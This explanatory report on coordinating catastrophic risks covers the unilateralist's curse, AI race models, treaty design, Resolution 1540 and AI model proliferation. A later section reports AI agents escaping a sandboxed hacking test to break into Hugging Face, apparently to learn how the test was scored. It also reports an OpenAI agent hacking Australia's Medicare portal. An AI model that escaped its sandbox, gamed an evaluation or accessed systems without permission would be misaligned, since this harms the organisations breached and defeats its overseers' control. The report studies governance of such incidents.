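| A majority vote | 3% | 97% |
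| All five must agree | 0.01% | 42% |

Voting does best overall because the group gets the answer wrong only if several voters make large errors in the same direction. But if a mistaken "yes" would be irreversible and a mistaken "no" would only cause delay, it may be worth requiring everyone to agree.

### Lifting the curse

Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in this position make themselves less likely to act alone, which they call the principle of conformity. They suggest three ways to do so.

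The simplest remedy is for the actors to share their evidence and talk. That can fail because they still disagree afterwards or do not know who the others are. Sometimes the information itself is dangerous, as when scientists are deciding whether to publish a method for making a virus more contagious.

An actor can also correct its own estimate without talking to anybody. Sensible bidders at an auction know that the winner is often the person who most overestimated the prize, so they bid less than they think it is worth. Similarly, a government can ask what the project is probably worth if everybody else has considered it and decided against it. If projects are as likely to be good as bad and vary in value about as much as the estimates err, each government should act only on an estimate above 0.54 when there are two of them, and above 1 when there are four. With four governments, this caution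 cuts the chance that the harmful project goes ahead from 50% to about 9%, while the useful project still goes ahead about 94% of the time. *Rational Unilateralists Aren’t So Cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, stresses that the curse mainly affects people who take their own estimates at face value. Real governments may well do that, and they cannot measure a project's value on a scale like this one.

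The remaining option is to keep one's own opinion but let a group or institution decide. American microbiologists did something like this in 1974, when they agreed to stop certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. They waited to resume them until a conference at Asilomar agreed on safety guidelines in February 1975.

Before a vote, somebody has to decide who takes part. If only countries able to carry out a geoengineering project could vote, a country that never developed the technology because it thought the idea was terrible would have no say. This would bias the result towards going ahead. But it might also be unfair to give a vote to a country that intends to ignore the result.

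### Does conformity block good actions?

*The Unilateralist's Curse Is Mostly Good*, another LessWrong post, argues that the world has benefited greatly from people who acted against the majority. Its examples include Ignaz Semmelweis, who told doctors to wash their hands, and Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who dismissed the false missile alarm of 1983. The post argues that people already face strong pressure to conform, and that a general rule against acting alone would add to it. It also claims that the harms are well known in fields such as weapons technology, so well-meaning people acting alone are at most a small part of the problem there.

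Bostrom and colleagues partly agree. They accept that their principle might have done more harm than good over all of history, and discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most people with access presumably thought he shouldn't. They reply that we may remember the successes better than the failures. They add that if people in the past were too obedient for other reasons, the curse may have helped to correct this, but that scientists today win prizes for being original.

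Petrov is a weaker example than he seems, because he refused to help others take a dangerous step rather than taking one alone. A system that requires several people to agree is supposed to allow such refusals. Watching whether patients died could show whether Semmelweis was right, and a hospital could have gone back to its old habits, whereas a country could not undo the release of a harmful virus.

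Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the mathematics but doubts that the curse matters in most situations. A chemist who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should pass it on, because years of trials will follow to look for such problems. He also doesn't expect a single city to start cooling the planet over the rest of the world's objections, since governments would negotiate first. He thinks the curse is serious for rare disasters, weakly regulated fields and new technologies, where society has not yet built such protections. His best example is research that made flu viruses more dangerous. The scientists relied on internal reviews and on reviewers who shared their priorities, which may work for ordinary research but had never been tested against the possibility of a pandemic. The example also answers the claim that the harms in dangerous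 fields are already well understood.

### When actors race

The governments in the last model all wanted the same thing. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) instead models several rival teams that each want to be the first to build a very powerful AI.

Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

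A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. If e is 0, the team does not mind who wins, and if e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, where no team could do better by changing only its own choice.

When two teams have e and μ both equal to 1, and neither knows its own capability or the other's, each chooses a safety level of 0.5 at equilibrium. If one of them lowered its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning would rise by 0.01. Winning is worth 0.5 more to it than losing, so it would gain 0.005. But it would also add a 0.01 risk of disaster in the half of cases where it was going to win anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by 0.005 and cancels the gain.

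With five teams, each would win only a fifth of the time, so a team would lose just 0.002 from the same cut in safety. Each therefore keeps cutting until its safety falls to 0.2. In general, when no team knows any team's capability, the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en.

The table applies the model's formulas to three situations. Each cell gives the chance of disaster with two teams and then with five.

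| What each team knows | μ = 1, e = 1 | μ = 1, e = 0.5 | μ = 5, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% → 80% | 0% → 60% | 0% → 0% |
| Only its own capability | 67% → 83% | 56% → 72% | 3% → 1% |
| Everybody's capability | 67% → 83% | 42% → 67% | 10% → 22% |

When μ is 1, a team can make up for any lack of skill by dropping its precautions. When μ is 5, dropping them makes up for only a fifth of the range in skill, so a team has much less reason to do it. Lower enmity also makes every case safer, or at least no worse.

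More teams usually mean more danger, but the table includes an exception. If skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own skill level, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to 1%. In this situation only low-skill teams cut corners. Five teams are unlikely to all be low-skill, so the winner is usually a high-skill team that took full precautions.

Knowledge of the teams' capabilities tends to increase the danger, because a leader who learns that a rival is close behind has a reason to hurry. But in the middle column, where enmity is moderate and skill matters little, the race is safer if everyone's capability is public than if each team knows only its own, because a leader who can see that it is well ahead can be more careful.

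This does not count against the inspections and data exchanges that supported nuclear treaties, because the teams in the model have no agreement to verify. Armstrong and colleagues also note that secrecy makes it harder to build trust and reach agreements, and they recommend merging teams, sharing discoveries and agreeing on common aims.

The model is also very simple. It assumes a single race in which the first team to finish takes everything and every team knows exactly how much risk it is running. Real developers know none of this precisely, and they may release many systems and learn from accidents along the way. The model's percentages are therefore not forecasts, though hostile rivals will plausibly cut more corners when doing so gets them further ahead.

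### Weakest links, best shots and sums

The economist Jack Hirshleifer introduced the terms "weakest link" and "best shot" for public goods in the 1980s. Scott Barrett's *Why Cooperate?* (2007) applied similar categories to global problems such as asteroids, polio and climate change.

In a weakest-link problem, everyone's safety depends on the least careful actor. Containing a virus that could start a pandemic is one example, because a single leak is enough. In a best-shot problem, the single best effort protects everybody. If one country deflects an approaching asteroid, nobody else has to. In a summed-effort problem, such as cutting greenhouse gases, the result depends on everyone's combined effort. That effort can still succeed if a few small countries do nothing about their emissions (a review of *Why Cooperate?* mentions Monaco and Montenegro).

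| Kind of problem | Catastrophic risk | What sets the level of safety | Effect of one more actor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest link | Escape of a pandemic virus | The least careful laboratory | Safety stays the same or falls |
| Best shot | Asteroid impact | The most successful attempt | Safety stays the same or rises |
| Summed effort | Extreme climate change | Everyone's cuts added together | Depends on whether it adds more cuts or more emissions |

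Suppose each actor has a 90% chance of doing its job. If all must succeed, the chance of safety is 81% with two actors and 39% with nine. If only one must succeed, safety is 99% likely with two actors and almost certain with nine.

One threat can involve several kinds of problem. Keeping a virus contained is a weakest-link problem, but inventing a vaccine against it is closer to a best-shot problem. A country worried about pandemics might therefore pay for better locks and training in the world's poorest laboratories while concentrating its vaccine money on a few excellent teams. *Transnational Public Goods* (2001) similarly concludes that milder versions of the two problems call for differently designed institutions.

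Nuclear weapons do not fit neatly into any of these categories. Barrett's *Why Cooperate?* has a separate chapter on "mutual restraint", where states agree on what they should not do.

### Why big treaties are often shallow

If many actors make a problem worse, they could all join a treaty to address it, but Barrett (1998) explains in *A Theory of International Cooperation* why such a treaty may not last. No world government can force a state to join or stay, so the treaty has to be self-enforcing, which means that no member would gain by leaving and that the others would really carry out any punishment they had threatened.

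In one of his examples, five identical countries are deciding whether to cut pollution. Cutting costs a country 4 and gives every country, including itself, a benefit of 3. A country that cuts alone loses 1 overall, so it won't. If all five cut, each gets a benefit of 15 at a cost of 4, for a net gain of 11.

| Countries in the treaty | What each member gets | What a member would get by leaving |
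|---|---|---|
| 5 | 11 | 12 |
| 4 | 8 | 9 |
| 3 | 5 | 6 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |

A country that leaves the group of five gets 12, because it still benefits from the other four's cuts and no longer pays for its own. The four could threaten to stop cutting as punishment, but the country that left would not believe them, because they get 8 each by carrying on and nothing by stopping. The same is true with four members and with three. With only two members, the threat works, because a country that cuts alone loses money and so would stop if the other left.

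If a cut costs c and gives every country a benefit of d, the largest number of countries that can sustain full cooperation is 1 + c/d, rounded down. Here that number is two, and it would still be two if there were 150 countries, even though each would gain 446 if they all took part.

Now suppose the cost is 149 and the benefit to each country is 1. All 150 countries can sustain this treaty, because if one leaves, the other 149 only break even and lose nothing by stopping. But when all 150 take part, each spends 149 to end up only 1 better off. In Barrett's model, a treaty can include almost everyone only when there is little to gain from it. He had already concluded in a 1994 paper that self-enforcing agreements achieve little when many countries share a resource.

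Governments can overcome the limit on membership by requiring less of members. Every country may sign if the treaty requires only what each was nearly willing to do anyway. *International Cooperation and the International Commons* (Barrett, 1999) describes the resulting choice as one between a treaty that is "narrow but deep" and one that is "broad but shallow". A high rate of compliance can hide how shallow a treaty is, since countries can easily obey a rule that requires little of them.

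### Exceptions to Barrett's result

The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer is broad and deep. Barrett points out that industrial countries gained so much from banning the chemicals that they would have done so alone, which reduced the temptation to free ride. The treaty also restricted trade with countries outside it, and these sanctions were credible because members did not want factories to move abroad. Rich countries paid poorer ones to take part. When Russia threatened not to comply, the other members successfully threatened to restrict its trade. Barrett doubts that the same method would work for climate change, because making almost anything releases greenhouse gases, so the sanctions would have to cover nearly all trade.

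A clearly visible danger can also bring many countries together. Barrett (2013) finds that treaties can easily coordinate countries if they know exactly where the threshold for catastrophe lies and avoiding it is worth far more than it costs. Suppose ten countries must each spend 10 to stay below a known threshold, and crossing it would cost each of them 50. If nine have paid, the tenth will pay too, because spending 10 saves it from losing 50. But if nobody knows where the threshold is, the tenth country's payment might lower the chance of catastrophe by only 5 percentage points. That is worth 2.5 to it, so it doesn't pay, and the others don't either for the same reason. Barrett (2012), in *Climate negotiations and approaching catastrophes*, warns that under this kind of uncertainty countries propose a target that is too weak, pledge less than the target requires and then do less than they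 pledged.

This is a problem for managing most threats in this field, because their thresholds are uncertain. Scientists still dispute how much soot from burning cities would reach the stratosphere, and nobody knows how capable an AI system would have to be to be dangerous.

Other economists get more optimistic results by changing the assumptions. In Colombo, Labrecciosa and Long's *A Dynamic Analysis of International Environmental Agreements under Partial Cooperation* (2021), members of an agreement cooperate only partly, and their number can be large and grow over time. VoxEU's *Global environmental problems need regional solutions* recommends negotiating with only the twenty or so largest emitters. Even if these talks split into two or three competing treaties, emissions would fall.

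Barrett also assumes that countries are identical, but real countries differ. Most members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty had no bomb programme to give up, so joining required little of them, and many wanted their neighbours bound by the same rule. The treaty's large membership therefore does not contradict his argument.

### When more actors make the world safer

The formula for small chances also applies to good outcomes. If nine countries each have an independent 20% chance of noticing a secret weapons programme, the chance that at least one notices is 87%. In 1986, a Swedish nuclear power station detected fallout from Chernobyl before the Soviet Union admitted there had been an accident.

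Extra actors can also provide a backup. Solar geoengineering would be dangerous if it stopped suddenly, so it might be safer if three countries could keep it going rather than one. If each had an independent 10% chance of failing, the chance of all three failing would be 0.1%, though a world war might well stop all of them at once. Outsiders can also restrain a conflict. In 1999 the United States pressed Pakistan to withdraw its forces from Kargil, where they were fighting India a year after both countries had tested nuclear weapons.

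None of this requires more countries to own the dangerous technology. Sweden had no nuclear weapons in 1986, and the United States relied on diplomacy in 1999. For weapons, it might be safest to have many observers but few owners.

The political scientist Kenneth Waltz went further in 1981, arguing that the slow spread of nuclear weapons could make the world safer because a state that might suffer a nuclear attack is careful about starting wars. The total risk would fall only if the risk from each state fell faster than the number of states grew. If two states each have a yearly risk of 1%, their combined risk is about 2%, so five states would be safer only if the risk for each were below about 0.4%. Scott Sagan, Waltz's best-known critic, replied that armed forces have accidents and follow bad routines even when their leaders want to be careful. The near misses of the Cold War support Sagan,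 and the absence of a nuclear war since 1945 gives Waltz some support, but there are too few cases to settle the argument.

Comparing one technology with another is even harder. In a preliminary working paper, *The Tragedy of Productivity*, Dasdan (2025) uses a "Tragedy Index" to claim that coordination on the most powerful AI is orders of magnitude harder than on nuclear weapons. AI may well be harder to control, but no record of past successes and failures could confirm a difference of that size.

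The models also take the number of actors as given, but governments can change it. In 1963, when four states had nuclear weapons, President John F. Kennedy warned that there might be 15 to 25 by the 1970s. Nine states have them today. South Africa built a few bombs and dismantled them, and Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the weapons left on their territory when the Soviet Union collapsed. Kennedy's forecast was wrong partly because governments negotiated the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the United States offered its allies protection while pressing some of them to abandon their own weapons programmes. Some countries might never have built a bomb anyway, but nobody can say how many.

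## What changes when companies, laboratories and individuals hold the technology?

Only states can join the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Companies, laboratories, armed groups and individuals are non-state actors, meaning they don't act for a government. A treaty usually binds them only after a government has made it national law.

Japan signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1993, but two years later it still had no specific law against making the nerve gas sarin. The religious sect Aum Shinrikyo made some and released it in the Tokyo subway in March 1995, killing more than a dozen people. The Japanese parliament banned sarin the following month.

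### From a treaty to a factory

In October 2003 Western governments intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya, which was secretly trying to enrich uranium for a bomb. A Malaysian factory had made the parts for the smuggling network of the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan. Malaysia belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and was not building a bomb. But it had no comprehensive law controlling exports of such equipment, and the company that owned the factory said it had thought the parts were for the oil and gas industry.

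The UN Security Council tried to close this kind of gap with *Resolution 1540* (2004). It requires every state to prohibit non-state actors from making, acquiring, moving or using nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and from attempting or financing any of these acts. States must also track and guard the materials for such weapons, police their borders and control exports. The Council acted under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which lets it bind every UN member, including countries that never joined the treaties on these weapons.

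A national parliament then has to write that duty into law. Malaysia's parliament passed a Strategic Trade Act in 2010, six years after the resolution. A company that wants to export an item on the government's list must apply for a permit and explain who will use the item and what for. Officials can inspect the goods and the company's records to check that the shipment matches the permit. If it doesn't, a court can fine the company or imprison its managers.

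The resolution leaves most of the details to each government. It calls for "appropriate effective" laws but doesn't list goods, set a minimum penalty or create an inspectorate. The chemical industry also faces an international check. Companies report certain chemicals to their government, which passes the figures on every year to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), and OPCW inspectors can visit the plants. OPCW (2026) counted 66 states with activities to declare that met the March deadline, down from 69 the year before.

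The chain from duty to statute, licence, inspection and penalty fails if any one link fails. If each of the five links works 90% of the time, independently of the others, the whole chain works only 59% of the time. A smuggler can also look for the country with the weakest chain, so there is a weakest-link problem among states too. In some places, none of the links work. Islamic State made mustard gas and used it in Syria and Iraq in 2015 and 2016, on territory where neither government could enforce its laws.

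### How the 1540 committee works

The resolution avoided the difficulty Barrett describes of persuading states to join an agreement, because the Council can bind them without their consent. Chatham House's legal briefing *Terrorism and Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004) noted that this was much quicker than negotiating a treaty. The process also gave most countries little say. The United States wrote the first draft, and the Council's five permanent members debated it among themselves for months before showing it to the other ten members, according to *UN Security Council Resolution 1540*, a history by the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will.

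A committee of all 15 Council members oversees the resolution, with help from a group of experts. It asks governments to report which laws they have. The chair of the 1540 Committee (2025) told states in October 2025 that 185 had reported at least once and eight never had. Updates are rarer. The United Nations counts 539 reports in total, about three per reporting state in more than twenty years, and only two states sent extra information in one recent year.

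The committee visits a country only by invitation. Between October 2024 and October 2025 it visited four, to help them write plans for carrying out the resolution. It also puts governments that need help in touch with the 46 states and 20 organisations that offer it, but it received only five requests in that year. Some governments may not need help, while others may not want to admit that their controls are weak.

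Because the committee works by consensus, a single member can hold it up. In March 2026 it had no chair and only six of its nine experts, according to Security Council Report's *Non-Proliferation* (2026). The United States wants the experts to work with less supervision, while Russia wants the committee to direct them strictly. The British diplomat MacNaughtan, in *Resolution 1540 remains as important to international security today*, complained that "unwarranted objections" were keeping the experts away from meetings where they could advise governments. She also called the resolution the only universal, legally binding instrument that obliges states to keep these weapons from non-state actors.

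The evidence on compliance therefore mostly concerns laws and reports rather than enforcement. A report can show that a country has an export law, but not that its customs officers inspect shipments. No terrorist group has killed large numbers of people with a nuclear or biological weapon, either before or since 2004, so the lack of such attacks since then doesn't show that the resolution worked. The resolution has clearly led some countries, such as Malaysia, to pass laws they lacked, but nobody has shown how many attacks or sales those laws prevented. The committee's next full review is due by December 2027.

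### How nuclear material, DNA and AI models spread

Resolution 1540 covers nuclear, chemical and biological weapons but not AI. Its approach would be difficult to extend to AI because it works best on things that are expensive, easy to see and sold by few suppliers.

| | Nuclear material | Made-to-order DNA | AI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | An enrichment plant costs hundreds of millions of dollars or more | A gene can cost less than $100 | Training a leading model costs at least hundreds of millions of dollars, but copying it costs almost nothing |
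| Visibility | Plants are large, and inspectors can measure the material | An order fits in an envelope and looks like ordinary research | Large data centres are visible, but a copy on a disk is not |
| Suppliers | Four companies sell most of the enriched uranium for power stations | Dozens of companies, and machines that make DNA in the buyer's own laboratory | A few companies lead, and more publish models that anyone can download |
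| Can anyone recall a copy? | Yes, if its owner cooperates | A laboratory can destroy a sample, but nobody can recall a published sequence | A company can switch off a model on its own computers, but cannot recall a downloaded one |

In 1994 the United States bought about 600 kilograms of highly enriched uranium from Kazakhstan and flew it out of the country. Governments cannot recall an AI model in this way once thousands of people have downloaded it.

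Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, draws a similar contrast between fission, which needs rare materials and complex infrastructure, and AI models, which spread cheaply after release. He also finds that in computing the ability to use a technology spreads fastest, while production stays concentrated among a few producers. So a government could know every company able to train a leading model without knowing who uses these models.

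A developer's control over how its AI model is used depends on whether it publishes the model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model behaves. Anybody can download the weights of an open-weight model, run it privately and remove its safeguards. Users of a closed model instead send requests to the company's computers, where the company can refuse or record them.

Open-weight models are behind the best closed ones, though estimates of the gap vary. In September 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 5.5 a score of 58 on its index of general ability. The Chinese company Xiaomi claimed 46.3 for its MiMo-V2.6-Pro, which put it ahead of other open-weight models. The best closed score had been 53 at the start of that month, so one release widened the gap by five points. Points don't convert neatly into months, but the research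 group Epoch AI estimated a lag of about a year in 2024 and about three months in 2025, using different methods.

These tests measure general ability, and a model's lag in a dangerous skill such as hacking could be longer or shorter. But even a one-year lag would be short compared with the six years Malaysia took to pass its export law.

There are good reasons to publish weights. In July 2026, in the same week that OpenAI disclosed a serious hacking incident, a large group of technology companies signed an open letter calling powerful open-weight models essential for competition, innovation and cybersecurity. Free Systems' newsletter *The Agents are Escaping* describes the two events as contradictory, because somebody will have to be liable when AI systems do damage. If a person does harm with a downloaded model, the developer may have no record of it and no way to stop it.

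### Control at the point of supply

When a technology has too many users to watch, governments can try to control something every user needs. For nuclear weapons, this is fissile material, the highly enriched uranium or plutonium that sustains the explosion. Uranium ore is fairly common, but enriching it takes specialised equipment that few companies make. In 1974, India tested a nuclear device using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The main nuclear exporters then formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which now has 48 members. They coordinate their export rules and tell each other when they refuse a sale.

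Telling other suppliers about refused customers becomes more valuable as suppliers multiply. Suppose each supplier turns away a dangerous customer 95% of the time. With one supplier, the customer has a 5% chance of success. With ten suppliers that decide independently, a customer who tries them all has a 40% chance, and with fifty the chance is 92%. But if the first supplier to refuse warns the rest and they all act on the warning, the chance stays at 5% however many suppliers there are. The Khan network evaded such controls partly by having parts made in countries outside the group, including Malaysia.

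DNA companies can screen orders by comparing the requested sequence with those of dangerous pathogens and checking that the customer has a legitimate reason to want it. Many of the largest have done this since 2009 through an industry association, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium. Screening costs money and delays orders, so a company that skips it can charge less and deliver sooner. A legal requirement would remove that advantage, but only in countries that enforced it. AI may also reduce the skill that a malicious customer needs. Machines that make DNA on a laboratory bench weaken the control further because their owners no longer have to order DNA from a company, although the manufacturer could build screening into the machine.

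Advanced chips are the obvious thing to control in AI. The American company Nvidia designs most of the chips that train leading models, Taiwan's TSMC manufactures most of them, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print their finest patterns. The United States has restricted exports of such chips to China since 2022. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and several liken chips to fissile material because their supply can be controlled. One of them, O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace", proposes that countries regulate their own most advanced AI, share its benefits widely and deny essential inputs to countries that stay out.

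The comparison between chips and fissile material has limits. Every new bomb needs more fissile material, but a developer needs a huge number of chips only once, to train a model, and can then copy the model as often as it likes. Chip controls can therefore delay the training of a dangerous model but do little after somebody has published its weights. Smugglers also evade the controls. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that they took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips into China in 2024. And restrictions give China a strong reason to build its own chip industry, which would add suppliers that the United States does not control.

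Hatz also relays the political objection that a group of advanced countries deciding who may buy chips could deepen global inequality, a complaint many states already make about the nuclear rules. The United States proposed international control of nuclear technology in 1946, and Boudreaux and colleagues, in one of the works Hatz reviews, conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it looked like a way to preserve American dominance. Other countries could view chip controls with the same suspicion.

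### AI agents that broke into other people's systems

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision. PBS's *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans* reports that the test environment was supposed to have no internet access. The agents found a way online and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, after concluding that it would have the solution to their test. METR, an independent evaluation group, later counted about 700 agents in the attack. It thought they were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored rather than steal the answers.

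OpenAI acknowledged the intrusion in a blog post, described in Scientific American's *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack*. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had entered three other organisations' systems without permission. In *Artificial intelligence agents going rogue fuel calls for regulation*, Brangham and Norris mention similar events at Meta.

Another of OpenAI's agents had already broken into a foreign government's system, though nobody outside the company knew it yet. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the case from emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament. Early on 19 June, an internal agent without the usual safeguards was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, it hacked into a statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public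 health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had read patient records.

OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after a review of billions of agent runs. The company waited another 29 days to tell Australia, then emailed an inbox where members of the public report security flaws. Staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, noticed the email almost 36 hours later and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email, three months after the break-in. The deputy prime minister had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the company formally told the government, according to Head Topics' *Australia to impose criminal penalties on AI companies after Medicare data hack*, a repost of Australian press coverage.

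The damage was small, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct implications minor. But a government that finds an intruder in its systems may not know whether it came from a company's test or a hostile state. If an American company's agent broke into a Chinese military network during a crisis, Beijing could easily suspect Washington. The direct line between Washington and Moscow was useful because each government controlled its own missiles. A government asked about an AI agent over such a line might know nothing about it, because the company running the agent had not told the government.

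### Who must tell whom, and who is responsible?

OpenAI seems to have had no legal duty to tell Australia. Data-breach laws usually put the duty on the organisation that lost the data, but Services Australia did not know it had lost any. California has required large AI developers to report certain critical safety incidents since January 2026, but its law mainly concerns incidents involving death, injury or catastrophic risk, and the reports go to California. The US–China channel for AI incidents, announced in September, doesn't include Australia.

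OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian parliament in October that they would welcome a reporting law, and acknowledged that they could currently choose whether to notify, according to Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. OpenAI's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, apologised at a hearing in Sydney. He said staff had treated the breach as a technical matter and contacted their technical counterparts, according to *OpenAI przeprasza* by the Polish broadcaster TVN24. The company now monitors its training runs in real time and notifies victims before it fully understands what happened. It had told New South Wales about another breach within 48 hours.

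On 10 November Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations of a government review. The official wording, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), is that the government should "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", which is weaker than the reporting requirement announced in headlines. Albanese also promised a regulator that could impose significant penalties, and he plans to introduce legislation in 2027. Companies that report promptly may get some protection from penalties, which would give them a reason to come forward, but too much protection would reduce their reason to prevent incidents.

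Criminal law has trouble with these cases because computer-crime offences usually require a person who meant to break in. Nobody at OpenAI appears to have told the agent to do so, and a court cannot convict an agent because it is not a legal person. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* describes one possible answer, a "failure to prevent" offence. A company would be guilty if its model did harm that the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent, and prosecutors would not have to prove that anybody intended the harm. Australia has had a similar offence for foreign bribery since 2024. It will be hard to decide which steps are reasonable while companies are still learning how their agents fail. OpenAI is not expected to face a penalty for the June breach.

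Under international law, a state does not normally answer for a private company's actions unless it directed or controlled them. It may still have to take reasonable care that people on its territory do not seriously harm other countries. In 1941 arbitrators held Canada responsible for fumes from a privately owned smelter that had damaged land in Washington State, but Canada had agreed to the arbitration beforehand. Australia raised the Medicare breach directly with Altman. Australia has some power over OpenAI because the company does business there, but it would have much less over a developer with no staff, customers or assets in the country.

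### A promise at the White House

On 29 September, ten days after news of the breach reached Albanese's office, six American companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed an accord on advanced AI with President Trump. The Associated Press and Forbes reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. Trump said he would appoint someone to oversee it. He called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

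Resolution 1540 relies on five links: a duty, a statute, a licence, inspectors and a penalty. The accord uses a promise instead of the duty and auditors instead of inspectors. It has no statute or licence behind it, and a company that breaks its promise faces no penalty. Auditors may also hesitate to criticise a company that pays them, a familiar problem in accounting.

AI companies made voluntary commitments to the Biden White House in 2023. In 2025, Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies on these commitments, using only what the companies had made public. The companies averaged about half the available points and did worst on protecting their model weights from theft. Some may have done more than they disclosed, but the commitments give other governments little reassurance if outsiders cannot check them.

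Self-regulation can still be quick. OpenAI changed its reporting practice within weeks of the Medicare scandal, while Australia's law will take until at least 2027. But OpenAI acted after public embarrassment, and a company under less scrutiny might not do the same. The accord also leaves out the Chinese developers of the leading open-weight models, which nobody can withdraw after release.

### Are a few companies easier to govern than many states?

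Few companies are at the frontier of AI, perhaps fewer than there are nuclear-armed states. They depend on huge data centres and on chips from a handful of suppliers. Most are in the United States or China, so two governments could regulate nearly all of them. Companies also lack sovereignty. A company that refuses an inspector in its home country can lose its licence, if the law requires one, whereas China can refuse to let inspectors see its missiles. The parliament of a middle-sized country got OpenAI to send an executive to apologise and explain what had gone wrong, which few nuclear-armed states would do.

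This is a good argument for acting while there are few leaders. It gives less reason to expect that governments will act, because a government may see its leading companies as an advantage over a rival and hesitate to slow them down. The companies may also understand the technology far better than the officials meant to inspect them. And the two governments would have to trust each other's enforcement, which raises the same verification problem that has held up nuclear talks between Washington and Beijing.

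The advantage is also temporary at any given level of ability. If open-weight models lag the leaders by between three months and a year, strict rules for today's leaders would give everyone else about that long to prepare before a similar model could be downloaded. Hospitals and ministries could use that time to fix the flaws that a hacking model would exploit. The time would help less if a technology let almost anyone cause mass destruction, as in Nick Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis", because there might be no defence to prepare.

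## How can reducing one catastrophic risk raise another?

A policy that makes one catastrophe less likely can make another more likely. Nuclear power, for example, slows climate change when it replaces coal, but it may also help more countries build nuclear weapons. Researchers call this a risk-risk tradeoff. The risk a government is trying to reduce is the target risk, and the one that rises as a result is the countervailing risk. Missile defence can involve the same tradeoff, since interceptors built to stop a small country's missiles could lead China to add warheads.

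One catastrophe can also lead to another. A nuclear war could cause worldwide famine, and hungry survivors without medicine would be more vulnerable to an epidemic. In other cases, a single cause raises several risks. Baum and Barrett (2018) point out in *Towards an Integrated Assessment of Global Catastrophic Risk* that the way people produce energy and food drives climate change, the loss of species and the depletion of fresh water. Hostility between great powers similarly raises the risks of nuclear and biological war.

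These relations require different remedies. A government facing a tradeoff has to work out whether the policy does more good than harm. If it fears that one catastrophe would trigger another, it can try to break the connection, perhaps by storing food for use after a war. If two risks have a common cause, one measure may reduce both.

Only a few hazards seem able to grow into a worldwide catastrophe. *Hazards with Escalation Potential*, a UN briefing (Stauffer, Kirsch-Wood and colleagues, 2023), used a research review and a survey of specialists to pick out ten from a UN list of 302, including deadly pandemics, nuclear winter and international armed conflict. It put climate change and AI in a separate group because either could create or worsen many other hazards. Its selection rests largely on expert opinion.

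### Four kinds of tradeoff

John Graham and Jonathan Wiener's 1995 book *Risk vs. Risk* sorts tradeoffs into four kinds, based on whether the risk an action creates or increases is of the same type as the risk it reduces, and whether both risks fall on the same people.

| Kind of tradeoff | Same type of risk? | Same people? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offset | Yes | Yes | Solar geoengineering holds back warming, then stops, and the warming returns within a few years. |
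| Substitution | No | Yes | Nuclear power lowers the worldwide risk from climate change and raises the worldwide risk of nuclear war. |
| Transfer | Yes | No | Solar geoengineering relieves drought in one region and weakens the monsoon in another. |
| Transformation | No | No | A dam replaces a coal power station, which helps distant coastal towns, but people downstream could drown if it breaks. |

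When a policy moves a risk onto other people, the total harm isn't enough to judge whether the policy is acceptable. A dam might save more lives than it endangers, but the people downstream could reasonably object that nobody consulted them about the risk.

### Working out whether a policy helps

Suppose the world faces a 20% chance of one catastrophe this century and a 10% chance of another, and neither affects the other. The chance of avoiding both is 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%.

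Now suppose a policy cuts the first risk to 15% but raises the second to some higher figure, q. The policy helps only if the new chance of avoiding both is above 72%:

0.85 × (1 − q) > 0.72

This is true as long as q is below about 15.3%. The chance of avoiding both risks improves to 74.8% if the second risk rises only to 12%, but falls to 68% if it rises to 20%.

A government will rarely know q that precisely. If it thinks 12% and 20% are equally likely, the average is 16% and the policy does slightly more harm than good. If its two guesses are 10% and 18%, the average is 14% and the policy is worth adopting. Experts on nuclear war or engineered pandemics often disagree by far more than two percentage points, so the analysis may not give a clear answer.

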